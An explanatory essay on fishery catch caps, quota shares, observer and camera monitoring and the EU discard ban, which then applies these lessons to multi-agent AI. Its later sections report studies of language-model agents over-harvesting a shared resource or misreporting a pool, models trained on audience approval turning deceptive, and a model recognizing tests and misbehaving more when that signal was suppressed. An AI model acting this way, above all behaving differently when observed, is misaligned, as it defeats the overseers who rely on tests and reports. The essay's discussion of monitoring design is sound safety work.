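A limit on the total catch can prevent overfishing even if every fleet would prefer to catch more. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which plans federal fisheries off Alaska, has had one since 1982 for groundfish (fish that live on or near the bottom) in the Bering Sea and around the Aleutian Islands. NOAA Fisheries' *Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands Optimum Yield Range for Groundfish Species* (2024) explains that the council replaced its yield targets for individual species with a combined range of 1.4 to 2 million tonnes a year. The range is based on average catches between 1968 and 1977. The fishery's management plan, *FMP for Groundfish of the BSAI Management Area*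 (2015), describes the range as 85% of a historical estimate of maximum sustainable yield (MSY).

Each year scientists calculate how much the fleets could safely take from each stock, and the council then lowers the limits until they add up to no more than 2 million tonnes. The table uses the limits proposed for 2026 in NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2025). (NMFS, the National Marine Fisheries Service, is the formal name of NOAA Fisheries.)

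| Stock | Safe catch by single-stock assessment (tonnes) | Proposed limit (tonnes) | Limit as a share of safe catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock, Bering Sea | 2,036,000 | 1,375,000 | 68% |
| Yellowfin sole | 267,639 | 145,000 | 54% |
| Rock sole | 158,225 | 75,000 | 47% |
| Pacific cod, Bering Sea | 141,520 | 123,077 | 87% |
| Arrowtooth flounder | 87,035 | 14,000 | 16% |
| All groundfish | 3,188,585 | 1,999,999 | 63% |

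The safe catch of Bering Sea pollock alone exceeds the cap. The cap does not reduce the cod limit; the gap in cod's row is the amount set aside for boats in Alaska's state waters. To stay under the cap, the council gives up most of the safe catch of arrowtooth flounder, which sells for little. The cap forces the council to make such trade-offs openly. When the council raised the cod limit in the Aleutian Islands by 519 tonnes for the final rule, it had to cut the limit for Alaska plaice by 518 tonnes, according to NMFS's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2026).

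The cap also gives managers some protection against bad estimates. National Fisherman reports that the council left the 2026 pollock limit nearly unchanged despite a 30% drop in biomass, and that the council's executive director cited the buffer the cap provided. If the safe catch also fell by 30%, it would be about 1.43 million tonnes, still slightly above the limit of 1.375 million. But that would leave almost no buffer, and a government shutdown had kept scientists from updating their assessments that autumn.

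NOAA Fisheries cites simulations in which the spawning biomass of every fished species declined without the cap. It also lists as weaknesses that the cap covers only groundfish and that managers can't adjust its range to new data because the range is now part of a statute. A tonne of pollock counts the same toward the cap whether or not the net also killed salmon, so managers set separate limits for salmon, halibut and crab. They also limit how much of the year's pollock boats may take before April from an area set aside for Steller sea lions.

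According to NOAA Fisheries, the approach has worked partly because the region has good data on its main species, only one state government and one council, and fish that mostly stay in US waters.

### Quota shares

Under a cap on the total catch, each crew still has a reason to fish fast, because whatever it doesn't catch before the fishery closes goes to someone else. By the early 1990s, this race had shortened Alaska's halibut season to a few days a year. In 1995, managers began giving each owner a guaranteed share of the total, and the season lengthened to about eight months. Bering Sea pollock has a similar system. After some set-asides, half of the catch goes to boats that deliver to plants on shore, 40% to factory trawlers and 10% to boats that deliver to processing ships at sea. Cooperatives divide the shore-based half among themselves.

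Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries in 2008 and found that those with tradable shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without. Governments may have introduced shares mainly where management was already good, which would explain part of the difference. Collapse in that study also meant a fall in the catch of the target species, so the result provides little evidence about anything else.

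A share of the cod catch doesn't give its owner a reason to protect skates. Crews who no longer have to race for fish can take the time to look for grounds with less unwanted catch, but they may also throw back small fish to save their quota for large ones that sell for more. Trevor Branch's 2009 review of how catch shares affect ecosystems found mixed results.

Managers can extend shares to the omitted species. When the US West Coast trawl fishery adopted shares in 2011, the shares covered several depleted rockfish as well as the main target species, and discarded fish counted against them. Discards fell sharply, but every boat also had to carry an observer, so it is unclear how much they would have fallen with shares alone.

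### Observers, cameras and the EU discard ban

Observers sail with the crew and record what comes up in the net. They are expensive, so many fisheries place them on only some trips and assume that the other trips are similar. Suppose observers cover a fifth of trips, and crews discard 5% of their catch when watched and 25% when not. The observers' data would show a discard rate of 5%, but the true rate would be 21%.

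The economist Chad Demarest found that boats in New England's groundfish fishery tended to make shorter trips and keep less fish when they had an observer aboard. The regional council later adopted a target of monitoring every trip, as long as federal money paid for it.

Cameras can cover every trip at a lower cost, although someone has to review the footage. In British Columbia's hook-and-line groundfish fishery, cameras record all fishing, but reviewers check only about a tenth of it against the crew's logbook. A crew whose logbook doesn't match may have to pay for a full review. Since crews don't know which tenth the reviewers will choose, it is safest to record everything honestly. After Australia put cameras on its eastern tuna boats in 2015, crews logged more discards and more encounters with protected species. They had most likely underreported both before, although conditions at sea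 also changed.

Between 2015 and 2019, the European Union phased in a ban on discarding without first putting cameras on most boats. The ban required crews, with some exemptions, to land all fish of species with catch limits and count them against their quotas. If crews complied, a fleet would have to stop fishing as soon as it filled its smallest quota. Fishing groups warned that this would close fisheries early in the year.

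Those closures mostly didn't happen. A committee of Britain's House of Lords that investigated six months after the ban took full effect considered this a sign that crews were still discarding. The European Commission reported in 2021 that its audits had found significant undocumented discarding and weak enforcement by member states. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much continues, because crews don't report illegal discards.

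A ban on discarding fish can be worse than no ban if nobody enforces it. Suppose scientists advise a catch of 100 tonnes and crews discard a fifth of what they catch. Before the ban, managers would set a landing quota of 80 tonnes. After it, they raise the quota to 100 because crews are supposed to land everything. If crews keep discarding a fifth, they must catch 125 tonnes to land 100. The EU raised many quotas this way. Its revised control rules require cameras by 2028 on boats of 18 meters or more that pose a high risk of breaking the ban.

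### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI agents can share a resource, using a simulated fishery called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. From a full lake, the agents can therefore take 50 tonnes a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, fishing ends for good.

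Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times on the fishery and five times on each of two mathematically equivalent scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The eight other models in the main comparison never did, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

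The four most successful models overused the shared resource 22% more when they could not talk to each other. When a selfish newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

The researchers also tried "universalization," which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and the average survival time rose by four months. This statement also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which weaker models had trouble calculating, so the gain may have come as much from having that number as from moral reasoning.

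Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. The models from the original study passed or failed as they had before. DeepSeek-V3, which was not in the original study, also passed. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month without the universalization sentence but lasted all 12 months with it.

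Results for groups of different models depended on the mix. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o mini succeeded in every run. With two GPT-4o minis, the group succeeded in one run out of three, and with three, it used up the fish in the first month, before the agents could talk. Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the problem as housemates clearing away trash, with what they describe as the same mathematical structure. Eight models that had failed the fishery test took this one, and five of them succeeded in every run. Passing or failing such a test therefore depends partly on the story, so it is an unreliable guide to how agents would treat a real shared system.

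Newer models do better when they have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of money that doubles each round, up to a limit. This game is easier than GovSim because everyone also earns a return on what stays in the pool. In some versions, one agent moves last and can see what the others took. That agent is either a "boss", which can take no more than anyone else in a round, or a "king", which can take everything that is left. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

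| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can misreport the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 succeeded in every run with a limit on what one agent could take, and in none without it. It also did worse than the older GPT-4o when there was a king. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

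Agents can also write their own limits. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents proposed laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and any law that passed bound everyone. When the lake could feed all five, groups with laws got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups without them, though this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could feed only four, groups with laws succeeded in 2.5% of runs and groups without them in none. Adding a starting reserve that the agents could vote to share out raised the figure to 27.5%.

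*Kant-Q* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents simpler than language models on the GovSim fishery. One group sustained the fishery for the full year and caught an average of 113 tonnes each, although agents took more than their sustainable share in 16% of their monthly catches. With an algorithm that learns a single action for all agents, each agent caught the maximum of 120 tonnes.

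All of these experiments test overuse of a resource that is measured exactly and that every agent wants. GovSim has no species that its score leaves out. Suppose the lake also held a fish that multiplies by 1.5 each month instead of doubling, and the same nets caught it at the same rate. Agents who took half of the fish every month would get a perfect score, but after a year only about 3% of the second species would be left.

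### Dividing the blame

When several agents cause a side effect together, it may be hard to determine which of them should change. If any one of the five fleets fishing at 0.08 stopped, the other four would still fish the slow species at a combined rate of 0.32, and it would die out. Each fleet could therefore truthfully say that its own fishing made no difference to whether the species survived.

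Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a way to divide responsibility among robots. In their example, one warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a corridor does no harm, but several at once block the way for people. A central monitor knows how bad each outcome is and gives each robot part of the penalty:

b_i = ½ × [P_max + (P − P_i)]

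blame of robot i = P × b_i / Σ b

P is the penalty for what happened, and P_max is the largest possible penalty. P_i is the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its shelf. The full formula also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Each robot then plans again, still putting its task first but avoiding blame where it can. Rustagi and Saisubramanian report that this reduced side effects in simulations and with real mobile robots.

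P − P_i is zero for all five fleets, so the formula gives each a fifth of the blame instead of clearing them all. For the same reason, it can assign blame to an innocent agent. Suppose two robots carrying large shelves block a corridor, incurring the maximum penalty of 10, while a third carries a small shelf. Either of the first two could have prevented the harm alone, so each has a b of 10. The third could not have prevented it, but its b is still 5, so it receives 2 of the 10 penalty points.

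The method also needs a monitor that already recognizes the side effect and can observe every robot.

### Competing for an audience

Fleets that share a stock compete for fish, and AI systems may compete for people's attention. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Another model simulated the audience, and training favored the messages this audience preferred over rival ones. The table shows the main results as relative changes.

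| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The side effects appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A seller who stays honest while rivals exaggerate loses customers to them, just as a fleet that limits its catch alone loses fish to the other fleets.

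The experiment is better evidence about optimizing for approval than about competition. A model with no rivals might have learned the same habits if it were trained to please an audience, as engagement rankings suggest. The experiment also used a simulated audience, and a large relative increase can be small in absolute terms if the starting rate is low.

### Caps and monitoring for AI agents

The Bering Sea cap relies on a quantity that managers can count, boats they can identify, and a council with authority over all of them. Some shared computer systems meet these conditions. A website's owner can count requests, link each to an account, and block accounts that exceed their share. The owner can also cap total requests, so that a thousand agents, each within its own limit, don't overload the server together.

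Most of the harms that worry people are harder to count. Computing power is countable, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But computing power is only loosely related to harm, much as the tonnes of groundfish caught are only loosely related to the number of crabs killed. A cap on deception would need an agreed way to recognize and count deceptive messages.

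Agents are also harder to identify than boats, which have registration numbers and return to port. One operator can run many copies of an agent under different accounts, so a limit on each account does little to restrict that operator's total use. A cap on the combined use of all operators avoids this problem, but quota shares and blame assignment don't.

The hardest condition to meet across companies is having an authority that can set a limit for all of them. A developer can cap its own agents' total use of a shared system, but nobody can do so for every agent on the open web. Shared limits can fail even where a commission exists, as when the krill fishery's regional caps lapsed because two members objected. Until an authority covers all the competitors, a developer that limits its agents may lose business to those that don't.

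Even where software logs everything an agent does, tests before release may have the same problem as fishing trips with an observer aboard, which is that behavior can change under observation. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model often recognized that it was being tested. Suppressing the model's internal signs of this recognition made it misbehave somewhat more in some tests. Random checks on records of ordinary use, like the camera reviews in British Columbia, would be harder to anticipate, as long as the agents can't alter the records and the reviewers don't work for the company whose agents they check.
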